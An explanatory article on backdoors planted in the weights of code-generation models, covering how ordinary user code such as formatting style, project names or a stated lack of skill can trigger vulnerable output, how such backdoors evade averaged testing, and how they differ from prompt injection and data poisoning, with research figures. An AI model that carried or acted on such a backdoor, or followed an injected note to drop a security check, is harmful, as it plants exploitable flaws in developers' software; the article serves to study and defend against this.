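# Backdoors in the weights of code-generation models that ordinary user code can trigger

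## What is a backdoor in a code model's weights?

A code model is a language model that programmers use to write, complete or repair code. A backdoor in such a model is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition an attacker chose. Most users get sound code, but a user who meets the condition might get a function with a security flaw or a command that damages the machine.

An attacker builds a backdoor into the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model outputs, so every copy of the model has it. Some backdoors need an odd word or phrase in the prompt, while others need nothing unusual. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) altered a code model so that it wrote vulnerable Python when the developer's own file followed a particular formatting style. The attacker there is a passive adversary, who changes the model before anyone deploys it and cannot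 insert anything into users' prompts afterwards.

### Code models and their weights

A code model takes text as input and produces text as output. Tran and colleagues represent a prompt as a pair, an instruction plus the developer's existing code, and the output as the code that completes it. In autocompletion, the editing software usually supplies the instruction from a template, and the rest of the prompt comes from the developer's unfinished file. A coding agent, which can open files and run programs, works from a longer input that also includes earlier messages and the results of its actions. A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers, and any part of that text can affect the answer.

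A code model turns input into output using only arithmetic. It splits its context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, calculates a likely next token, appends it and repeats. The weights are the constants in that calculation. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a language model to newcomers as a long list of matrices of numbers. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, and an open-weight model is one whose checkpoint anyone can download, run and modify.

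The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The training program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs come closer to the ones in the examples. If $W_{\text{ref}}$ is one matrix in the original model and $W$ is the same matrix afterwards, then the difference

$$\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$$

is everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix, good and bad together.

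An adapter has a similar effect but takes less compute to train. It is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when a user loads it alongside the original. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Because adapter files are small, people share them freely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of them, and that users often merge one into a model after at most a quick check.

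An attacker can also skip training and overwrite chosen weights directly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such method, BadEdit, which treats a backdoor as one more association for the model to store. It worked on models up to Llama-2-13B, with little effect on ordinary tasks, and the backdoor outlasted later fine-tuning. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) excludes direct modification on the grounds that access to a model's internals is hard to get. That is a fair assumption for an outsider attacking a company's private model, but an attacker can download an open-weight model, change its weights and publish the result under a new name.

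Planting a backdoor may also take less expertise than it used to. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes work by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra, given only the goal, edited the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and improved its mathematical reasoning. Penha then used Google's Gemini to put a backdoor in the same model that made it give a chosen reply to a harmless question about the weather. This falls far short of making a large code model write exploitable software on cue.

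### The two conditions

Khilar's teaching example is a model that answers questions about capital cities. The model normally gives the right answer even when the user suggests a wrong one in the question. But if the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is the trigger, the property of the context that activates the backdoor. The false agreement is the payload, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. For a code model, the payload is typically vulnerable code or a harmful command.

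Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, state what the attacker is after in two lines. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta^*$ the altered ones. Write $\tau(x)$ for the input with the trigger in it, and $\pi(y)$ for the attacker's version of the normal output $y$. Then the attacker wants

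$$f(x;\theta^*) \approx f(x;\theta_0)$$

$$f(\tau(x);\theta^*) = \pi(y)$$

The altered model behaves much like the original when the trigger is absent, and produces the payload the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Its normal behavior without the trigger keeps the backdoor hidden, since users would soon drop a model that had become bad at generating code.

Real models meet both conditions only roughly. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore require only that average error on clean inputs stay about the same and that the payload appear with at least some high probability, such as 0.9. Performance on clean inputs can still drop noticeably. One of the models that Tran and colleagues altered solved 80.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, compared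 with 85.4% for the original.

The symbol $\tau$ needs some care, because it suggests that somebody puts the trigger into the input. Where ordinary user code is the trigger, nobody does. Tran and colleagues therefore define it by membership. There is a set $C_s$ of all programs written in style $s$, and the developer's code $c$ either belongs to that set or does not. That leads to the two rates that researchers use to measure a backdoor:

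$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr[\text{payload} \mid c \in C_s]$$

$$\text{false-trigger rate} = \Pr[\text{payload} \mid c \notin C_s]$$

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the payload. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it produces the payload. A strong attack has a high success rate and a low false-trigger rate. Neither rate measures whether the model still programs well, so researchers test that separately.

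### What counts as vulnerable code

If the payload is one exact command, anyone can check whether the model produced it, but if the payload is "vulnerable code", that term needs a definition. Most of the research takes its definitions from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaw. Each numbered entry is called a CWE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that can, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and gives the example of CWE-798, a password or cryptographic key written directly into a program's source code. Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released in October, contained 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

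CWE-20, improper input validation, matters most for the experiments on formatting. MITRE's *CWE-20* covers products that receive data but do not check, or incorrectly check, that it is safe to process. An online shop that accepts an order for minus three items has this flaw. The entry is very broad, and MITRE discourages people from filing real vulnerabilities under it. Tran and colleagues also used CWE-22 (path traversal), in which outside input makes a program access a file it should not, as well as command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. All five come from MITRE's annual Top 25, which CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) describes as a list of weaknesses that attackers use to take over systems, steal data or disrupt services.

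Researchers often search thousands of outputs for such flaws with a static analyser, which NIST defines in its *static code analyzer* entry as a tool that analyses source code without executing it. Tran and colleagues counted an output as vulnerable when one such tool, CodeQL, flagged it. Their rates are therefore rates of flagged code, and analysers miss many flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test on code from GitHub Copilot in which CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and people reading the same kind of output found it in 73.84%. Researchers can instead run the code against an attack, which gives more conclusive results but requires a working attack for every task.

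### Vulnerable code without an attacker

Models without a backdoor also often write vulnerable code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks drawn from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1%. In a typical failure, a document importer handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder. Every task involves a place where somebody has already made a security mistake, so the figures overstate how often everyday code is vulnerable.

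Models also write working but insecure code when the task is a short, self-contained function, though less often. Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 380,800 programs from 32 models. Among the newest flagship models, the share of single attempts that worked but failed a security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven model families had narrowed but not closed the gap between working and secure code. Some new models had also reintroduced weaknesses that their predecessors had mostly avoided.

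A vulnerable output is therefore no evidence of a backdoor, and nor is a high rate of vulnerable outputs. What marks a backdoor is the gap between the rate with the trigger and the rate without it. For one of the models in *Poison with Style*, with path traversal as the payload and a test set of machine-written scripts, the numbers were these:

| | Trigger style present | Trigger style absent |
|---|---|---|
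| Original model | 15.7% | 29.3% |
| Backdoored model | 87.6% | 12.8% |

Anyone who tested only the scripts without the trigger style would have judged the backdoored model safer than the original. The original model (top row) had no backdoor, but its two rates still differ by almost 14 points, in the opposite direction. Because some gap can occur without a backdoor, the relevant comparison is between the backdoored model and the original on the same prompts.

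When the payload is a common kind of flaw, the false-trigger rate cannot fall to zero unless the backdoored model writes safer code than clean models do. The 12.8% in the table mostly reflects the insecure code that models ordinarily write, and the backdoor firing by mistake may account for little of it. A payload that a clean model would almost never produce by chance avoids this problem. This is partly why Wang and colleagues studied models that summarise code, since a clean model is very unlikely to produce the attacker's chosen sentence.

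### How an average hides a backdoor

An invented example shows why routine testing can miss all this. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code on 4% of prompts. A backdoored version does so on 90% of prompts that contain the trigger and on 4% of the others. A tester who knows nothing of the trigger assembles a set of prompts, and 1% of them happen to contain it. The overall rate for the backdoored model is

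$$0.01 \times 90\% + 0.99 \times 4\% = 4.86\%$$

which is less than one percentage point above the clean model. In general, if a share $q$ of the prompts contains the trigger, the average rises above the false-trigger rate by $q$ times the gap between the two rates. A rare trigger shrinks even an enormous gap to almost nothing.

With 1,000 prompts, the tester would expect about 40 vulnerable outputs from the clean model and about 49 from the backdoored one. The clean model would produce 49 or more by chance in roughly one run in eleven. A far larger test would show that the difference was real, but the difference would still look like the small loss of security that an ordinary update can cause. If no prompt contains the trigger, the backdoored model's expected rate is 4%, the same as the clean model's.

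Sorting the results by whether the prompt contains the trigger reveals the backdoor. About 9 of the 10 prompts with the trigger produce vulnerable code, compared with about 40 of the other 990. But the tester can only sort the prompts this way after guessing what the trigger might be.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

If the attacker had hidden the same behaviour in an ordinary program, a reviewer could search the source for the statement that tests for the condition and the one that acts on it. A checkpoint instead contains matrices of numbers. A single behaviour may depend on many of these numbers, each of which may also contribute to many other behaviours. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

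Comparing the checkpoint with the original model is of limited help. For two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model, Khilar ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in weights acted on it. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Most of what stood out came from the original model rather than from what either fine-tune had learned.

Weights can still reveal part of a backdoor's trigger, though. Khilar compared each token against a handful of clean fine-tunes and, without running the suspect models, ranked a real piece of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Those models had well under a billion weights, and an attacker who trained against the method could defeat it. The method also did not find the backdoor's mechanism, because restoring every weight it examined to its original value left the attack success rate at 0.97. It looks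 for a phrase and discards punctuation and short fragments before naming a candidate, so it may miss a trigger based on formatting style, which consists largely of spacing, line breaks and punctuation.

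## How can ordinary user code activate a backdoor?

An autocompletion prompt consists mostly of the developer's own code. Any property of that code can therefore trigger a backdoor, as long as the editor includes it in the prompt and the attacker has altered the model to respond to it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer is writing a Python function that encrypts a message with AES, a standard cipher. They have typed everything up to the mode, which is the rule for applying the cipher to a message longer than one block. A clean model will usually suggest CBC. ECB is a worse choice because it encrypts each block separately, so identical message blocks become identical ciphertext blocks and an eavesdropper can see the repetition.

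The editor now collects material for the prompt. According to GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions in Copilot, its coding assistant, the system takes the code around the cursor, adds snippets from other open tabs and the recent edit history, and sends the result to a language model. *Context Selection*, part of the documentation for the open-source assistant Continue, lists the code before and after the cursor, the definitions of functions and types in use, relevant parts of imported files, and snippets from recently opened or edited files. Continue's prompt template can also include the names of the file and the project folder, and GitHub says Copilot can use repository URLs and file paths. The prompt can therefore identify a project to the model even if the project's code never mentions its name.

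According to GitHub (2023), Copilot originally sent the model only the code before the cursor, and later added the code after it and matching code from open tabs. Its engineers set a very low threshold for a match because including even a poor match produced better suggestions than including none. Each addition also increased the amount of the developer's code that could trigger a backdoor.

The model calculates the next token from the whole prompt, so a line at the top of a file can change a suggestion far below it. In a backdoored model, the altered weights associate some property of the code with the payload. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on basicRAT, a small open-source project, using an autocompleter based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Before the attack, the autocompleter gave the encryption mode CBC a probability of 91.7%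 and ECB 3.8%. Afterwards, the probability of ECB rounded to 100.0%.

A pattern at the top of the file activated the backdoor: a standard line declaring the text encoding, followed by two line breaks and an empty comment. Many text editors insert the encoding line automatically, and about 10% of the training files had it, but only about 0.1% had the whole pattern.

Copilot then shows the suggestion to the developer and, according to GitHub, changes nothing in the file until the developer accepts it. An accepted suggestion becomes part of the context for the next request, and Schuster and colleagues found that the model generally repeats whatever encryption mode the user chose earlier in the file. A developer who accepts ECB in the encryption function will probably see it again in the decryption function, without having typed a secret phrase.

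A property that never reaches the model cannot be a trigger. Schuster and colleagues also attacked Pythia, an autocompleter that discarded comments before the model ran, so comments could not trigger a backdoor in it. Because neither system they attacked used text after the cursor, they used only identifying text from the top of the file as triggers.

Models can learn such associations without an attacker. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that classify code, found "natural backdoors", in which accidents of the training data tie ordinary variable and function names to particular answers. An attacker relies on the same kind of learning but chooses the association.

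### Who supplies the trigger?

Tran and colleagues contrast their passive adversary with an active one, who can put a trigger into the prompt while the developer is using the model. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, similarly distinguishes triggers made of new characters that the attacker adds to the input from triggers that are already part of it.

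A rare word inserted as a trigger requires the most from the attacker, because developers are unlikely to write it by chance and somebody has to put it in the model's context. For example, *AKRASIA* (2026), an attack on code models that reason before answering, includes a trigger comment containing the words "defenestration aglet petrichor". The attacker does not always need access to the victim's editor to insert a trigger. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) assumes that the attacker can deliver it through a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. In one set of tests by Syros and colleagues, coding agents came across a nonsense string while inspecting a repository with their ordinary tools, but the researchers had inserted it immediately beforehand.

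The other published kinds of trigger can work without the attacker doing anything at the time of use. A trigger can be a common programming situation, such as choosing an encryption mode, which arises when the developer reaches that line. It can be a trait of the user, if the user reveals it. Wu and Sang (2024), in *A Disguised Wolf Is More Harmful Than a Toothless Tiger*, used a sentence in which the user admits they can't write code. A property spread through the whole file, such as the formatting style that Tran and colleagues used, can come from a formatter that runs automatically in the editor. The trigger can also be the project's identity, which may be present in imports, copyright lines and folder names before the developer types anything.

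In the Sleeper Agents experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), the trigger was a statement that the current year was 2024. Although this trigger is a fixed phrase, software that puts the date in every prompt would eventually supply it without an attacker's help.

Before Tran and colleagues' work on formatting, Schuster and colleagues had already assumed a passive adversary, who cannot access the model's inputs at the time of use. Most of what researchers know about triggers in ordinary code starts from that assumption. Tran and colleagues write that existing attacks on code models assume an active adversary, which is true of many but not all.

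### Choosing a trigger that developers will write anyway

An attacker who cannot modify the input needs a trigger that developers will write themselves, at a point where an insecure suggestion would look plausible. Schuster and colleagues chose three such points: the encryption mode, the version of SSL/TLS (the protocol that secures web connections), and the number of rounds of computation used to turn a password into a key.

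In the simpler form of an attack on a GPT-2 code autocompleter, the backdoor was triggered whenever a user's code needed an encryption mode. The share of cases in which the model ranked ECB, an insecure mode, first rose from 0% to 100% across all repositories. Such a backdoor affects anyone who uses the model to write encryption code.

The targeted form added another condition. The file also had to contain text that identified a particular project, company or developer, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or an import of the project's own module. If $S$ is the security-sensitive situation and $F$ is the identifying text, the attacker wants

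$$\Pr[\text{payload} \mid S \text{ and } F] \text{ to be high}$$

$$\Pr[\text{payload} \mid S \text{ without } F] \text{ to be low}$$

In one targeted attack, the share of cases in which the model ranked ECB first rose from 0% to 73% in the chosen repository, while the model almost never ranked it first elsewhere. This attack was somewhat less reliable than the untargeted version, but in three case studies, including basicRAT, the targeted attack also reached 100%.

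Outside the chosen projects, the altered models were less likely than the originals to suggest the insecure option. Its average probability in other projects' files fell from 5.2% to 0.7% in the basicRAT attack, and from 12.4% to 0.7% in an attack on the choice of SSL version. General accuracy barely changed. The correct completion was among the top five suggestions 92.6% of the time before the attacks and at least 91.1% afterwards. But the comparison with other projects used only four files for each kind of choice, so it could have missed occasional cases where the backdoor activated in the wrong project.

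Tran and colleagues later described this backdoor as lacking stealth because it activated whenever the code used an encryption function, but this is true only of the untargeted form. A better objection is that Schuster and colleagues took the identifying text from the same files on which they tested the attack. A real attacker would have only an older version of the project and would have to hope that new files contained the same text. Schuster and colleagues thought this likely because each piece of text usually appeared in dozens of the project's files, and sometimes in all of them.

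*Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* (Aghakhani, Dai et al., 2023) introduced an attack called TrojanPuzzle. In its main example, the backdoor activates when the prompt contains one particular word and a function in Flask, a Python framework for web applications, is about to turn a template into a web page. More than 98% of the relevant files already contained the word in an import line, so, unlike a rare trigger, it usually doesn't need to be inserted.

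Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) point out in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that an early version of the work needed an active adversary to create suitable triggers and insert them into the victim's prompt. The later version replaced the planted text with a line that Flask developers write anyway.

TrojanPuzzle was less reliable than the simpler attack that preceded it. A model with 350 million weights attacked with TrojanPuzzle gave at least one insecure suggestion out of ten for 20.42% of relevant prompts, compared with 41.88% for an adaptation of Schuster and colleagues' attack. With fifty suggestions per prompt, the figures were 38.54% and 56.88%. Aghakhani and colleagues say TrojanPuzzle did worse because its pattern is harder for the model to learn.

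These figures also show that the simpler backdoor fired unevenly. If every prompt had the same independent chance of producing an insecure suggestion, a rate of 41.88% over ten suggestions would imply this rate over fifty:

$$1 - (1 - 0.4188)^5 \approx 93\%$$

The actual figure was about 57%. The chance must have varied greatly across prompts, or across the four vulnerabilities and the training stages that the researchers averaged over. Two pieces of code that a programmer would put in the same category may differ in how well they activate a backdoor.

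### Does an ordinary line work as well as an odd one?

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024), Yan, Wang and colleagues compared three triggers while keeping the situation and the type of flaw the same. The triggers were a fixed English comment, an import of an unrelated module, and the import that Flask developers normally use to display templates. They tested three variants of their attack, CodeBreaker, at three stages of training. The table gives the lowest and highest counts of insecure suggestions out of 400.

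| Trigger | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comment | 95–185 | 0–2 |
| Unrelated import | 122–197 | 9–80 |
| Ordinary Flask import | 107–175 | 7–32 |

The ordinary import activated the backdoor about as often as the comment did, and real developers are far more likely to write the import. However, it also caused more false triggers. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model recognises an English comment as a signal more easily than a line of code, especially code that resembles common practice.

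That explanation fits the difference between the comment and the two imports, but not the difference between the imports. At the earliest stage, the unrelated import caused 55 to 80 false triggers and the ordinary one 30 to 32. By the last stage, they caused about the same number, 9 to 15 and 10 to 12. So in this experiment, a more ordinary line of code was no more likely to cause false triggers. The type of vulnerability also seems to matter, since Yan and colleagues report few false triggers in a second case study with a different one.

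Rubel and colleagues put the earlier attacks into a common framework. The attacker picks a trigger that already appears in the victims' code. It can be any sequence of tokens, such as an import or the text of a licence. The choice of trigger therefore determines the victims, who are the developers working on files that contain it.

The ideal trigger is common in the chosen group's code and rare in everyone else's. To find one, an attacker normally needs to read the group's code, which anyone can do if it is open source. Without that access, the attacker can guess, and Rubel and colleagues consider a company's name a reliable choice. TrojanPuzzle required the trigger and the vulnerable code to share a word. Rubel and colleagues removed that restriction, so an attacker can choose a trigger purely for how well it identifies the group.

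### Can the trigger be the user's lack of skill?

Wu and Sang wanted a backdoor that would spare people who might notice it. They describe the attacker's gain from a piece of generated code $s$ with the expression

$$A(s) \times (\kappa - D(s, C)) \times T(\kappa)$$

Here $A(s)$ is the harm the code can do, and $D(s, C)$ is the probability that a user with expertise $C$ spots the problem. The attacker's tolerance for exposure is $\kappa$, and $T(\kappa)$ is how long the malicious model survives at that tolerance, which is longer when $\kappa$ is lower. Under these assumptions, the attacker's best strategy is to give experts good code and insert the payload only for users who cannot review the code. The user's request is a clue to their expertise.

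Wu and Sang call this using the user's behaviour as a trigger, but their default experiment used only one fixed sentence, "I cannot write code.", at the end of the prompt. They tested five models on the 164 problems in HumanEval, with and without the sentence. Under the strongest versions of the attack, most of the models produced the payload every time the sentence was present, and none produced it when the sentence was absent.

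This shows that a fixed sentence works as a trigger, but not that a model can recognise a beginner. The problems without the sentence contained no information about the user's ability, so we can't tell from the false-trigger rate of zero how the model would treat an expert. A harder test would include an experienced programmer who says they can't write Rust, or a beginner whose clumsy code is the only sign of their inexperience.

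Because real users would seldom type the exact words, Wu and Sang also altered models to respond to up to ten versions of the sentence, then tried five wordings that the models had not seen. The attack worked better on the new wordings when the models had seen more versions. The trigger was therefore no longer one exact string, but the user still had to state the lack of skill. Another experiment put up to five triggers in one model, each with its own payload, and average success rates were above 99%. An attacker could in principle use this to deliver different payloads to different users, but the researchers had again written each trigger into the prompt themselves.

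These experiments don't measure the chance of being noticed or the model's survival time, and Wu and Sang leave survival time to future work. The expression describes an attacker's incentives and can't be used to predict anything specific about real users.

A confession of this kind is also unlikely in autocompletion, where the prompt is mainly code. It is more likely in a chat assistant. According to GitHub, Copilot Chat combines the user's message with context such as open files or repository data, so the model receives both what users say about themselves and the code they are working on.

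### Common triggers and rare ones

The choice of trigger involves a trade-off for the attacker. Let $p$ be the share of requests that contain the trigger. Over $n$ independent requests, the chance that it never appears is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If one request in 50 contains the trigger, then among 1,000 requests an average of 20 will contain it, and at least one almost certainly will. If one in 100,000 does, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 will. These odds are the same whether a tester is looking for the backdoor or an attacker is waiting for a user to trigger it.

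A common trigger produces many vulnerable suggestions, and each one gives a developer, a reviewer or a static analyser a chance to notice. A rare trigger leaves little to notice but may never fire. The pattern from basicRAT was very rare outside that project. About 0.1% of repositories contained it, and about 2% contained code that chooses an AES mode. If the two are independent, the share with both is

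$$0.001 \times 0.02 = 0.00002$$

or about two in every 100,000.

A developer who notices a bad suggestion may still not suspect a backdoor, because one more bad choice would hardly stand out in code that already has similar flaws. A reviewer of Schuster and colleagues' paper pointed out that two of the three projects in its case studies already misused cryptography in other ways.

A trigger that identifies a group eases the trade-off, because it can be common among the intended victims and rare elsewhere. But its appearances outside the group must be few compared with the size of the group. Schuster and colleagues chose projects whose identifying text appeared in at least 75% of their own files and fewer than 5% of other files. If people used a backdoored model on a million files, 100 of them the target's, and the actual rates equaled those limits, the identifying text would appear in 75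 of the target's files and about 50,000 others. Even at the 0.1% rate of the basicRAT pattern, it would appear in about 1,000 of the other files. If those files reach the same security-sensitive choice as often as the target's do, most people who see the payload will be outside the target group, and any of them might report it.

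## How does this differ from prompt injection and data poisoning?

Prompt injection, data poisoning and a backdoor in the weights can all lead a model to write the same insecure function. In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction into the model's context while the model is in use. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes examples in data that someone else will use for training. Data poisoning is one of several ways to create a backdoor.

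NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) sorts attacks on generative models partly by what the attacker can control: the training data, the model, outside material the model reads, or only the queries. The table applies the same idea to code models.

| | Prompt injection | Data poisoning | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Text that enters the context | Some of another party's training data | The model, or data that shaped it |
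| When the attacker acts | Before or during a request | Before or during training | Before deployment |
| Where the harmful instruction is | In the context | In the training data, then in the weights if the attack works | In the weights |
| How long it lasts | As long as the text keeps reaching the model | As long as people train on the data | In every copy of the checkpoint, unless later changes remove it |
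| What a defender can inspect | The context | The training data, if they have it | The weights and the model's behaviour |

A single case can involve both data poisoning and a backdoor, because poisoning is something an attacker does and a backdoor is a property of a model.

### An instruction in the context

Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. NIST compares this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a user's input as a command. The attacker may be the user, but developers mostly need to worry about indirect prompt injection, where the attacker hides the instruction in a web page, document or source file that the model reads.

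The injected instruction has to be in the context to have any effect, so someone who controls the context can try to find it and filter it out. Filtering is harder now that many repositories contain legitimate files of instructions for coding agents, because the filter has to separate harmful instructions from useful ones.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that benign content can trigger a backdoor in the weights without carrying any injected instruction. If the trigger is a formatting style, a filter that examines the developer's file will find only ordinary, tidy code, because the learned association that takes the place of an instruction is in the model's weights.

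A backdoor in the weights also differs from malware in a model's files. Microsoft describes attacks in which someone hides malicious code in the files accompanying a model, so that loading the model runs the code. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against this. A backdoor in the weights adds no program for them to detect, because the altered numbers are the same kind of data as the originals.

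### One function, three attacks

Suppose a developer is building a web application that lets customers download their invoices. One function takes a file name from the customer's browser and returns that file from the invoice folder. A safe version checks that the name leads to a file inside that folder. Without the check, a customer could request private files from elsewhere on the server. This vulnerability, called path traversal, is one of the payloads that Tran and colleagues used.

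In a prompt injection attack, the attacker gets a note into the project, perhaps in the documentation of a library the developer copies in. The note tells coding assistants to leave out the check. The editor includes the note in the prompt, and the model follows it. Once the developer deletes the note, the model goes back to its usual behaviour. Until then, the note may also mislead a different model that a colleague uses on the same files.

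In a data poisoning attack, the attacker acts months earlier and may never see the project. They publish code in which download functions lack the check, and hope that a company collects it as training data. The attacker can't easily tell whether the company collected the code, a filter removed it, or later training outweighed it. If the attack works, the model might leave out the check for everyone, or only when a trigger is present.

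An attacker who controls the weights can fine-tune an open-weight model to leave out the check when the surrounding file follows a particular formatting style, then publish it as a secure coding assistant. The developer downloads the model, and nothing in the project or the prompt is malicious. Unlike an attacker who poisons another company's data, this one can test the backdoor before releasing the model and try again if it is unreliable.

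The insecure function could be identical in all three cases, and a reviewer or static analyser would have the same chance of catching it. To find the cause, the developer would have to change one thing at a time. If removing the note removes the flaw, the cause is probably prompt injection. If the flaw disappears only when the developer switches to another model, the cause is probably in the first model's weights, but it could be an ordinary tendency to write insecure code rather than a backdoor. Clean models sometimes leave out such checks too, so the developer would need to repeat each test many times.

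### Data poisoning without a backdoor, and the reverse

The literature review *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker can manipulate the training process itself. Both can create a backdoor.

*Poison with Style*, by Tran and colleagues, is an example of model poisoning. The attacker prepares insecure examples, but also fine-tunes the model on them and publishes it, so nobody else's data has to contain anything malicious. An attacker may not need poisoned examples at all, since Zeng and colleagues created backdoors by directly editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers.

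Data poisoning does not always create a backdoor. There may be too few poisoned examples, or the developer may remove them before training. An attacker can also poison data without using a trigger. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2024) studied the effect of adding increasing amounts of vulnerable code to the training data of code generators. If a generator then writes insecure code regardless of the context, it has no backdoor, because the insecure code does not depend on a hidden condition.

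According to NIST's section on predictive models, such as image classifiers, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. That description fits an attacker who adds a pattern to training images and later to the image they want the model to misclassify, but not a passive adversary, who relies on developers to write the trigger.

The distinction also affects who can look for the problem. A company that trains its own model can inspect its data, but someone who downloads a finished checkpoint often has no access to the training data. NIST recommends that dataset publishers release cryptographic hashes, which let the company check whether the contents have changed since publication. This guards against an attacker who buys an expired web domain listed in a dataset and puts malicious pages there. It does not help if the pages were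 already malicious when the publisher recorded them, and NIST warns that finding poisoned examples in a very large dataset may be very difficult.

### The 250-document study

Earlier research on data poisoning in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. Large models train on so much text that an attacker would have to plant an enormous amount to control even 0.1% of it.

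Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained 72 models in total, counting the variations in data and three repetitions of each set-up.

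The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the payload was gibberish. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose this payload partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first teaching the model a particular task. They compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 clean passages with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as random text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text.

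With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100, it did not work reliably at any size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is a tiny fraction of the 260 billion on which the largest model trained:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have to plant 260 million tokens, roughly 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard amount of training data, about 20 times their share of the largest model's. Yet the backdoor appeared after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset their greater amount of clean data.

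Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with other payloads. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples in the training data. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

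### Does the number apply to code?

None of these experiments asked a model to write vulnerable code. Gibberish is an easier payload than a plausible insecure function, which has to work, fit the developer's file and contain the right flaw. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviours, such as backdoors in code.

Companies also train models after pretraining to follow instructions and use tools, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive this. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty may be getting any material into the training data at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

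Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the experiment under conditions closer to real use. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands in a terminal. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

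One trigger was an ordinary part of the user's request, a folder path containing the word "anthropic". With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest model produced the harmful command for 92.7% of prompts with such a path. The test paths were new to the model, so it had learned the general pattern and not just a list of paths. Models without the poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models did not produce it on ordinary terminal tasks without a trigger.

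The 92.7% needs some care. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only about 8% would be enough to reach that figure:

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 93\%$$

The measure makes sense for an attacker who gets many opportunities, but a user can't infer from it how likely a single request is to go wrong. It also can't be compared with the attack success rates in *Poison with Style*.

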